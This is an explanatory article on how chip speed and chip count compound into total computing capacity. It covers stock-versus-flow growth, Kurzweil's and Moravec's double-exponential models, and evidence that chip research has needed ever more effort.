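# Faster Computers and More of Them: How Unit Speed and Total Capacity Compound

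## Unit speed, number of units and total capacity

Computing capacity is the rate at which a machine, or a group of machines, can do arithmetic. It grows when engineers make each processor faster and when buyers put more processors to work. The two gains multiply, so total capacity grows faster than either unit speed or the number of processors. Someone who knows only how quickly chips improve will therefore underestimate how quickly the world's computing grows. The rest of the growth comes from larger budgets and more factories, though people who see only the total may credit it to chip designers.

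The usual measure is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A unit is whatever one chooses to count, e.g., a processor, an AI chip or a running copy of an AI model. Unit speed, *s*, is the number of operations that one unit completes per second (FLOP/s). Unit count, *n*, is the number of units in a machine, a fleet or the world. Total capacity is their product:

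C = s × n

Where the units differ, *s* is their average speed. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) apply the identity in its simplest form by adding up the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed for every chip in the machine. For mixed fleets, researchers often use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

Dividing total capacity by the number of units gives the average unit speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip was worth about 2.5 H100s. Shipments had risen about 65 percent from the previous quarter while their capacity had doubled, so the average chip was about 21 percent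 faster (2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21).

"Speed" also depends on the type of work, so a growth rate is hard to interpret without knowing which operation it measures. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives two Epoch AI estimates of one-year growth in the total capacity of all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. Peak capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity for agentic inference, meaning the number of requests the chips could serve at once from AI models working through long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

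### How growth rates combine

If unit speed *s* is multiplied by *a* each year and the number of units *n* is multiplied by *b*, total capacity after one year is (a × s) × (b × n), which is *ab* times what it was. For example, if speed and the number of units each grow 60 percent, capacity grows 156 percent, not 120. The extra 36 percentage points arise because the added units are faster too.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm of the yearly multiple is the logarithmic growth rate, and dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by that rate gives the doubling time in years. The table shows this calculation for two factors that each grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, about the rates that Pilz and colleagues found in the largest AI machines.

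| | Yearly multiple | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit speed | 1.6 | 0.47 | about 18 months | about 17-fold |
| Unit count | 1.6 | 0.47 | about 18 months | about 17-fold |
| Total capacity | 2.56 | 0.94 | about 9 months | about 280-fold |

When two growing quantities are multiplied, the reciprocals of their doubling times add, so two 18-month doubling times combine into one of 9 months. Some authors prefer base-10 logarithms and measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, gives a single rate in all three forms. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, equivalent to doubling every nine months or gaining 0.40 OOMs a year.

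### Steady growth and accelerating growth

If unit speed and the number of units each grow at a constant rate, total capacity does too: s₀aᵗ × n₀bᵗ = C₀(ab)ᵗ, an exponential with a larger base. In the worked example, capacity grows 2.56-fold every year. The sixth year adds about 110 times as much capacity as the first, which people call acceleration in everyday speech, but the percentage growth rate stays the same.

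Accelerating growth here means that the percentage rate itself rises. If that rate rises exponentially, the growth is double exponential, as in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's equations for computing. Suppose capacity again starts by growing 2.56-fold a year, but the logarithmic rate rises by a fifth each year. After six years, capacity is up about 11,000-fold, compared with 280-fold at a constant rate, and it grows tenfold in the sixth year alone.

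The growth rate of total capacity is the sum of the growth rates of unit speed and number of units, so it can rise only if at least one of them rises. An outside push, such as a jump in spending, may cause this. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of five large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026 at 118 percent above the same quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives growth of about 70 percent for the large cloud companies in 2025. If the faster pace lasts and the money goes into more chips rather than higher prices or buildings, the number of chips could grow at a rising rate, but one jump is not enough to establish a trend.

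The other possible source is feedback, where existing capacity helps to make units faster or more numerous. Any exponential already contains a kind of feedback, because each year's addition is proportional to what is already there, so feedback accelerates growth only if it raises the percentage rate. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle between 2019 and 2025 in which investment paid for better machines, the machines produced more capable AI, and capable AI attracted users and more investment. Yet they summarize the growth of the leading machines over those years with a single rate, 2.5 times a year, which is consistent with a cycle that kept the rate high without raising it.

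On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal steps upward represent equal multiples, so constant exponential growth at any rate appears as a straight line. The line bends upward if growth accelerates and downward if it slows. Without a chart, one can time each tenfold increase. At a constant 2.56-fold a year, each takes about two and a half years; if the intervals shorten, growth is accelerating.

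The test needs a long enough record, because hardware improves in steps. Epoch AI fitted a straight line on a log scale to the quarterly performance per dollar of AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and found average growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. But growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over such a short period, the apparent acceleration may reflect only the arrival of one product line. Apparent slowdowns need the same caution. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in quarterly chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

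### Stock and flow

A stock is the capacity installed at a moment, and a flow is the capacity added over a period. Both can grow exponentially, but at different rates, and writers often confuse them. On an older page, Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity", a stock, had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales, a flow.

The two rates are linked. Suppose the stock grows by a multiple *h* this year, so that this year's additions equal (h − 1) times the old stock. If additions then grow by a multiple *g*, the stock's multiple next year is

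h′ = 1 + g(h − 1)/h = 1 + g − g/h

When *h* is larger than *g*, h′ is smaller than *h* but still above *g*. The growth of a stock that is growing faster than its flow must therefore slow towards the flow's rate, unless the flow speeds up. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. For example, a stock of 10 would triple to 30 through additions of 20. If additions keep growing 2.7-fold, the next year adds 54 and brings the stock to 84, which is 2.8 times the previous one. The year after that, the multiple is 2.74.

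The gap was wider for agentic inference. The stock grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI therefore expects slower growth. Smaller gains per chip are a further reason to expect it. By Epoch AI's model, the step from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied inference capacity per chip by eight, and the next step, to the VR200, will multiply it by about 2.2. Growth in the capacity added each quarter may therefore slow too, while the stock's growth rate is still falling towards it.

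Conversely, if a stock grows more slowly than its flow, perhaps because it contains many old machines, its growth rate rises towards the flow's. Its line on a log chart then bends upward even though additions grow at a constant rate, so one has to check the flow before calling such a bend double exponential growth.

If annual additions stop growing, the stock still rises by the same amount each year until retirements catch up. For this reason, Epoch AI notes that the stock could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. When sales grow quickly, most of the stock is recent. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 60 percent of all the capacity ever sold, and the latest two years for 84 percent. Epoch AI likewise notes that, in its own sales data, recent shipments would dominate the stock even if chips never wore out.

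### Serial speed and throughput

For many purposes, a faster unit is not interchangeable with an additional one, even though doubling s and doubling n have the same effect on the product s × n. Suppose a bakery with one baker and one oven takes four hours to make a loaf, because the dough has to rise before it is baked. If the owner adds nine more bakers and nine more ovens, the bakery can sell ten times as many loaves a day, but a customer who orders a loaf at six in the morning, before any dough is made, still waits until ten. To serve that customer sooner, the owner has to shorten the steps, with a quicker yeast or a hotter oven.

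The loaves per day are throughput, the total output per unit of time over all tasks running side by side. The four hours depend on serial speed, which is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step must wait for the one before. More units raise throughput, provided there are enough separate tasks to occupy them, but they don't speed up a strict chain. Most real jobs mix the two kinds of work, and Amdahl's law gives the maximum speedup that adding processors can bring to such a job.

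An AI chip's unit speed, given by its FLOP/s rating, is the throughput of one chip, not its serial speed. A modern chip does many operations at once, and as Pilz and colleagues point out, its designers optimize it for parallel arithmetic on large grids of numbers. A new chip with twice the rating might get through a long chain of dependent steps hardly any faster than the old one. Even growth in *s*, the factor usually described as "faster computers", can therefore consist largely of more work done in parallel.

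### Other ways to split the same growth

Total capacity equals unit speed times the number of units. It also equals price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar of hardware) times the dollars spent, and energy efficiency (FLOP/s per watt) times the watts of power. Each split is exact as long as both factors describe the same machines. Pilz and colleagues provide enough data to compare all three splits for the leading AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, with the price-performance figure derived from their growth rates for capacity and cost.

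| Split | Growth in the first factor, per year | Growth in the second factor, per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip × number of chips | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| Price-performance × spending | about 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Energy efficiency × power | 1.34 | 2.0 | 2.68 |

The products differ a little because the researchers estimated and rounded most of the rates separately. The rows all describe the same growth, so a factor from one row cannot be combined with a factor from another. Multiplying the 1.6 for chip speed by the 1.9 for spending gives about 3.0 a year, which overstates the growth more than threefold over six years. Faster chips cost more, so part of the additional spending buys speed that the 1.6 already includes. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, so its performance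 per dollar is about 37 times higher.

The choice of split also changes where growth appears to have come from. Logarithmic growth rates add up, so comparing them is a fair way to divide the credit. By that measure, the number of chips accounts for half of the growth in the leading machines, while spending and power each account for about 70 percent. These shares are consistent because a newer chip is faster, costs more and uses more electricity than the one it replaces. The third row is more useful to someone worried about power supply, and the first to someone studying chip design.

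The same arithmetic applies to whole companies as well as single machines. OpenAI's data-center power grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power grew 3.2-fold and capacity 4.4-fold, so each watt supported about 1.4 times as much computing as before. Forecasters also split growth this way, sometimes combining a stock with a flow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of computing capacity would grow 2.25 times a year, based on yearly gains of 1.35 times in chip efficiency and 1.65 times in chip production. Production is a flow, so its growth rate can stand in for the stock's only once the two rates have converged.

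An account of any period of growth in computing has to answer three questions. The first is which factor, unit speed or number of units, contributed more to the growth over a stated period, using one consistent way of separating the two. The second is whether growth in one factor led to growth in the other, for example because money earned with faster machines paid for more of them, and whether this raised the rate of growth or only sustained it. The third is what the added capacity changed in the world, since some tasks need a faster sequence of steps and others need only more units working in parallel.

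## Kurzweil's model of double exponential growth

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim that faster chips and more chips together accelerate change. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a short 2004 statement for the website Edge, he wrote that each chip was doubling in power every year at the same cost while "the number of chips being manufactured is growing exponentially". The product of two steady exponentials is another steady exponential, so the growth rate rises only if the two are linked.

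Kurzweil bases his model on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers lead to better designs. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to it, which speeds up the design work further.

### The equations

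Kurzweil turned this argument into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. V, which he calls the velocity of computation, is the number of calculations per second that one unit of money buys. It is therefore price-performance, not the speed of a single chip. The simplest version has two assumptions:

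V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The constant c₁ is the price-performance that each unit of knowledge yields, and c₂ is the rate at which each unit of price-performance adds to knowledge. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. In this model, computers already help to improve computers, but the growth rate, c₁c₂, is constant.

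Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, which start at c₃ and grow at a constant rate c₄:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The product NV is spending times price-performance, i.e., the capacity that the money buys. Knowledge now grows in proportion to that capacity, and substitution gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W. The growth rate of W is c₁c₂N, so it rises exponentially along with N. Dividing both sides by W and integrating from time zero gives

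W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(exp(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, and V has the same shape because it is proportional to W. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) started from the same assumptions but printed a solution with t² in the exponent, which the 2005 version corrects. Under the t² formula, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage, so growth is faster than exponential but not double exponential. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) repeated the t² form and called it "double exponential".

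Suppose price-performance initially doubles every four years, and resources double every ten years. Each doubling of resources then halves the doubling time of price-performance.

| Years elapsed | Resources | Doubling time of price-performance | Price-performance | Price-performance if resources stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 years | 12 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 year | about 1,800 | 32 |
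| 30 | 8 | 6 months | about 40 million | 181 |

After thirty years, the additional resources have directly multiplied total capacity by eight, because people buy eight times as much computing per year at any given price. Indirectly, by speeding up research, they have raised price-performance to about 220,000 times the level it would otherwise have reached. Almost all of the model's remarkable growth therefore depends on the assumption that price-performance grows at a rate proportional to resources. If resources stopped growing, price-performance would return to ordinary exponential growth at the rate it had reached. The model also has no term for research becoming harder as knowledge accumulates.

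### Models that reach infinity

Kurzweil's resources grow at a fixed rate whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg questions this, since better technology presumably enriches the economy that pays for computers. If N rises with any positive power of W, the equation takes the form (leaving out constants)

dW/dt = W^a, with a greater than 1

Kurzweil also considers this form. With W = 1 at t = 0, the solution is W = [1 − (a − 1)t]^(−1/(a − 1)), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(a − 1). When a is 2, W doubles at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many occur before t = 1. Doubling times also shrink in a double exponential, but much more slowly. The hundredth doubling takes roughly half as long as the fiftieth, and W stays finite at all times.

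In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that even an exponent slightly above 1 produces the infinity, though it occurs later as the exponent gets closer to 1. If knowledge initially doubles every two years, his solution reaches infinity after about 2.9 years with an exponent of 2, 29 years with 1.1 and 290 years with 1.01.

Kurzweil rejects all such equations because he finds unlimited knowledge implausible in a world whose matter and energy seem limited, and because he thinks the historical data fit a double exponential. He proposes a weaker feedback instead, dW/dt = W + W ln W. He argues that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Starting from W = 1, the solution is exp(exp(t) − 1), another double exponential. The result is fragile, though, since Moravec found that squaring the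 logarithm makes W infinite in finite time again.

The argument from finite resources is also weaker than it looks, because finite matter and energy rule out endless double exponential and ordinary exponential growth too. These limits therefore don't show which equation best describes the next few decades. Sandberg makes a related point by comparing growth models to theories of gravity, in which a mathematical infinity marks the limit of where the theory applies. He considers a growth model more plausible the better it fits the past and present, even if it breaks down later.

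Moravec's earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), comes closest to the idea of multiplying speed by number. Moravec first assumed that every addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so V = exp(W). A constant human workforce adds knowledge at a steady pace, which gives ordinary exponential growth in speed. If computers do the research instead, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. He judged the first assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones.

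In one variant, the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge, W, so total computing power is W². Unlike in Kurzweil's model, the number of computers grows because knowledge does. With a steady human contribution added, the equation is dW/dt = W² + 1, and its solution, W = tan t, reaches infinity at t = π/2. If only the power of each computer grew with knowledge, the result would be an ordinary exponential.

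The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had reached a similar result without any growth in spending. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, begins at the point when machines can match the whole human community of computer scientists at an affordable price. He sets the size of that community, c, to 1 and lets it grow as money buys artificial researchers. With x for computing power per dollar, and R for annual spending, his equations are

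dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff sets A at 0.1733 so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years while the community stays at its original size. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, in which c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. An R of 1 means spending enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices. He calculated that c then reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because cheaper computing buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still.

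Solomonoff wrote that infinite results like this one usually show that the equations have broken down, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. He recognized that this growth depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which in the past had required radically new technologies.

### The historical record

Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, beginning with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. He plotted the speed that $1,000 bought for each machine, adjusted for inflation. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time of his 2001 essay, so the points curve upward on a logarithmic scale.

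Kurzweil expected this growth to continue because a new technology would take over as each old one reached its limits. Each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. He counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology in the series. He thought transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next.

Both the essay and the book fit the same formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is calculations per second for $1,000:

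S = 10^[6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1930 | 0.005 | 2.8 years |
| 1958 | 16 | 2.0 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |

The growth rate in this formula rises slowly, by a factor of 3.4 in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of price-performance rises exactly as fast as the resources for computing, so the model fits the data only if those resources also grew by 1.2 percent a year. His appendix puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Working backwards at 1.2 percent gives about $300 billion a year in 1905, which is implausible because the machines on his chart were then census tabulators.

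Actual resources must have grown far faster than that, so the growth rate of price-performance responded to them much less than proportionately, perhaps because research became harder. An investor's blog post, *moores law over 125 years* (2023), which extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023, goes further and calls the growth of computing "exogenous to the economy". If that were right, resources would not affect the rate, and Kurzweil's second feedback loop would not exist.

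Other critics have doubted the trend itself. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law, the best-known part of the record, had never described the industry accurately and had survived because people kept changing its meaning. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote about the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, which he thought doubled every year. By 1975 he was writing about the most complex chips and expected the number of components on them to double every two years by the end of the decade. In the 1990s the law commonly meant that computing power at a fixed cost doubled every 18 months. Tuomi thought this flexibility let people choose the data that supported their view.

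Moore's 1975 analysis was an early attempt to separate the sources of growth. He estimated that since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area and miniaturization had made their components 32 times as dense. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip, and Moore attributed a further factor of 100 to clever design. Tuomi was suspicious of that factor because Moore had needed it to arrive at a chip with 64,000 components, while the memory chip he cited held 16,384 bits. Moore lowered his forecast because he expected the gains from clever design to run out, so he was predicting that growth in components would soon slow at a time when Kurzweil's series was speeding up.

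Kurzweil's 2001 essay answers part of this criticism by treating Moore's law as one episode in a longer history and rejecting the number of transistors as a measure. He argues that speed per dollar also captures improvements in computer design, such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. Using one measure throughout avoids the changes of definition that Tuomi described. But Kurzweil chose famous machines rather than a random sample or the cheapest available each year, and one calculation on a census tabulator is hard to compare with one on a personal computer. His answer also does not address Tuomi's argument that the semiconductor industry developed under unusual economic conditions, with supply running ahead of demand, and that those conditions were changing.

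The economist William Nordhaus, working independently of Kurzweil, traced the cost of standard calculations back to manual arithmetic in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A long logarithmic chart would also bend upward if growth were exponential at one steady rate before such a break and at a faster steady rate after it, so the bend alone does not establish double exponential growth.

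The model is harder to reconcile with recent data, because it predicts that costs will fall faster and faster. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. That is also well below the rate in Kurzweil's formula, which has price-performance more than doubling each year by then.

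### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's book predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second "around the year 2023". He chose that number as the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of the human brain, and estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. The earlier essay gave the same year for a target of 2 × 10¹⁶.

The forecast does not specify precision, the number of bits that represent each number in a calculation, which makes a large difference. A convenient test is the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card in 2023, which launched at $1,599. The table uses Nvidia's peak ratings, without the doubling Nvidia advertises for calculations that can skip zeros, and excludes the cost of the rest of the computer.

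| Precision | Operations per second | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 5.2 × 10¹³ | about 190-fold |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | about 24-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | about 12-fold |

So the forecast was too optimistic at every precision. The RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999, offers almost the same peak performance per dollar at each precision.

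Most of the shortfall comes from the discount Kurzweil assumed for neural networks. His 2001 essay's figures for 2000 onward assume the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. On that assumption, $1,000 needed to buy only about 10¹⁴ conventional operations per second in 2023, and the RTX 4090 came within a factor of two of that in 32-bit arithmetic. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones made operations on this card only eight times cheaper, and using 4-bit numbers made them only 16 times cheaper.

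Kurzweil argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years. That is true if growth keeps accelerating. A tenfold shortfall delays his dates by about three years at the growth rate his formula gives for 2023, but by nearly six at 49 percent a year. If consumer hardware improved at that slower rate from 2023, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2031 using 8-bit numbers, and in about 2036 using 32-bit numbers.

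## The research effort behind Moore's law

In Kurzweil's model, price-performance grows at a rate proportional to the resources devoted to computing. Chip development since 1971 provides a test of that assumption, because economists have estimated how much research went into it. Research effort rose many times over, while the rate of progress stayed about the same.

### What Moore's law counts

In its most familiar form, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches that make up a processor's circuits. Doubling every two years means growing 41 percent a year, or about 35 percent as a logarithmic rate, the figure economists use.

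The transistor count has a long record, but it is a rough substitute for unit speed. In most modern processors, most of the transistors are in the cache, a memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic circuits. Extra transistors therefore raise unit speed only if designers find a good use for them, which became harder once clock speeds stopped rising. Kressel argues in an essay for the OECD, however, that innovations outside Moore's law still add processing power as transistors approach their physical limits.

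### Eighteen times the research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This contradicts a common assumption in growth economics, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Under that assumption, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

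In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result, the "effective number of researchers", is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. It includes spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers as long as firms pay them less.

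By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, transistor counts followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the economists treated their growth as a constant 35 percent a year. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, which halved it about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

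The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as research into chips.

| R&D included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Every firm's R&D, scaled by the semiconductor share of its patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialist firms | 11-fold |
| All R&D of semiconductor firms, with the same half weights | 26-fold |
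| Intel only, scaled by patents | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD only, scaled by patents | 352-fold |

The figure for Intel is so high because the company was tiny in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's estimated R&D. A sample that left out the leading firms of that time, such as Fairchild, would greatly exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues therefore included those firms, but they acknowledge that some of this bias may remain.

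The blog Nintil raised the opposite worry, that Intel, which dominates R&D spending in the later years, may have become worse at finding ideas even if ideas had not become harder to find. Since 2016, the speed of its rival AMD's processors on a standard benchmark had risen about sixfold, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's, though AMD may have benefited from Intel's discoveries and now relies on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Nintil therefore repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on fitting more transistors onto a chip and leave processor design to others. Their effective research effort rose 8.11-fold between 1995 and 2015, and adjusting for consumer prices instead of wages gave almost the same answer. Nintil concluded that the original result stands. The narrower sample strengthens that result, because an eightfold rise in 20 years is steeper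 than an 18-fold rise in 43.

### The idea production function

Economists summarize the relationship between research and progress in an idea production function. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) traces the usual version to a 1995 paper by Jones. Leaving out a constant, it is

g = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, here the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is g, and R is research input. The exponent λ measures how much additional research helps at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. When λ is 3/4, for example, doubling R raises the growth rate by only 68 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A reduces the growth rate from a given amount of research by 13 percent.

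Taking logarithms and differentiating shows how the growth rate changes over time. With g_R for the growth rate of research input, and g′ for the rate of change of g,

g′/g = λg_R − βg

If research input grows exponentially, its growth rate g_R is constant. The growth rate of technology, g, then settles at λg_R/β, because it rises whenever it is below that value and falls whenever it is above. Technology therefore grows steadily, which matches the history of chips. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and estimate that β is 0.2 for semiconductors by dividing the 7 percent annual fall in research productivity by the 35 percent annual growth in transistor counts.

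With these values, the equation predicts that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and by then would have been doubling only every eight years. The additional resources kept growth from slowing but did not accelerate it.

A single permanent increase in research effort has a large effect that takes time to appear. Suppose effort doubles and then continues to grow at 7 percent a year. Growth in the number of transistors per chip jumps from 35 to 70 percent a year, falls to 47 percent after ten years and eventually returns to 35 percent. By then, chips have 32 times as many transistors as they would otherwise have had, a gain equivalent to ten years of Moore's law.

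Steady growth therefore requires firms to keep expanding their research. Bloom and colleagues think firms did so because chips are useful in almost every industry, so demand was strong enough to justify ever more expensive improvements. Better chips attract money for further research, but this feedback loop sustained the growth rate without raising it. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the rising cost of research is unsustainable and has probably contributed to the recent slowdown in the growth of computing power.

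By the same measure, ideas became harder to find more slowly in semiconductors than in any other field. The working paper puts β at 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and at 4.5 or more for corn yields. Research productivity in semiconductors still fell quickly because research effort grew so fast that it advanced the field very far.

### Percentage gains or absolute gains

All of this measures progress in percentages. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that an idea might add a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, while research effort had risen 18-fold, so by this measure research productivity rose 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, similarly finds it unsurprising that doubling the density of a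 modern chip takes more researchers than doubling that of a 1970 chip, since the modern chip is already millions of times denser.

The production function is consistent with both calculations. Multiplying it by A gives the number of transistors added per year, R^λ × A^(1 − β). With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each researcher's absolute contribution grows in proportion to A^0.8 while the percentage contribution shrinks in proportion to A^(−0.2). Both trends hold whenever β is between 0 and 1. When β is exactly 1, constant research yields constant absolute gains. An OECD essay gives a close example from American farming. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, so their growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 percent.

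Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience and that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question for compound growth, which depends on percentage rates. The criticism of their definition does weaken the broader claim that scientists are running out of good ideas, which the transistor record cannot establish.

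### When computers do the research

So far, people have supplied the research. Now suppose that computers supply all of it, and let A stand for the speed of each computer. N is the number of computers doing research, and it grows at a constant rate n (here a growth rate, not the unit count). Research input is then their total capacity, R = N × A, and the production function becomes

g = N^λ × A^(λ − β)

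g′/g = λn + (λ − β)g

Faster computers now do more research, which raises growth with exponent λ, but they also leave harder problems for the next round, which lowers growth with exponent β. The net effect depends on which exponent is larger.

If λ is smaller than β, growth settles at the rate λn/(β − λ). The feedback makes this rate higher than it would be if only N contributed to research, but g would still decline towards zero if the number of computers stopped growing.

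If the exponents are equal, the two effects cancel, leaving g′/g = λn. The growth rate then rises exponentially, so technology grows double-exponentially. Kurzweil's model is the case where both exponents are 1. As in that model, the acceleration lasts only while the number of computers keeps growing.

If λ is larger than β, each improvement in speed raises the growth rate even when the number of computers is fixed. Technology then becomes infinite in finite time, as in Moravec's equations with an exponent above 1. With a fixed number of computers, this happens after 1/[(λ − β)g₀] years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. Adding computers makes it happen sooner.

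The table shows how long speed takes to double if λ is 1, the number of computers grows 7 percent a year, and speed initially grows 35 percent a year. Both growth rates are logarithmic.

| β | Doubling time at the start | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | steady at 5 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 years | keeps shrinking, never reaches zero |
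| 0.2 | 2.0 years | 38 days | – | infinite speed after 3.2 years |

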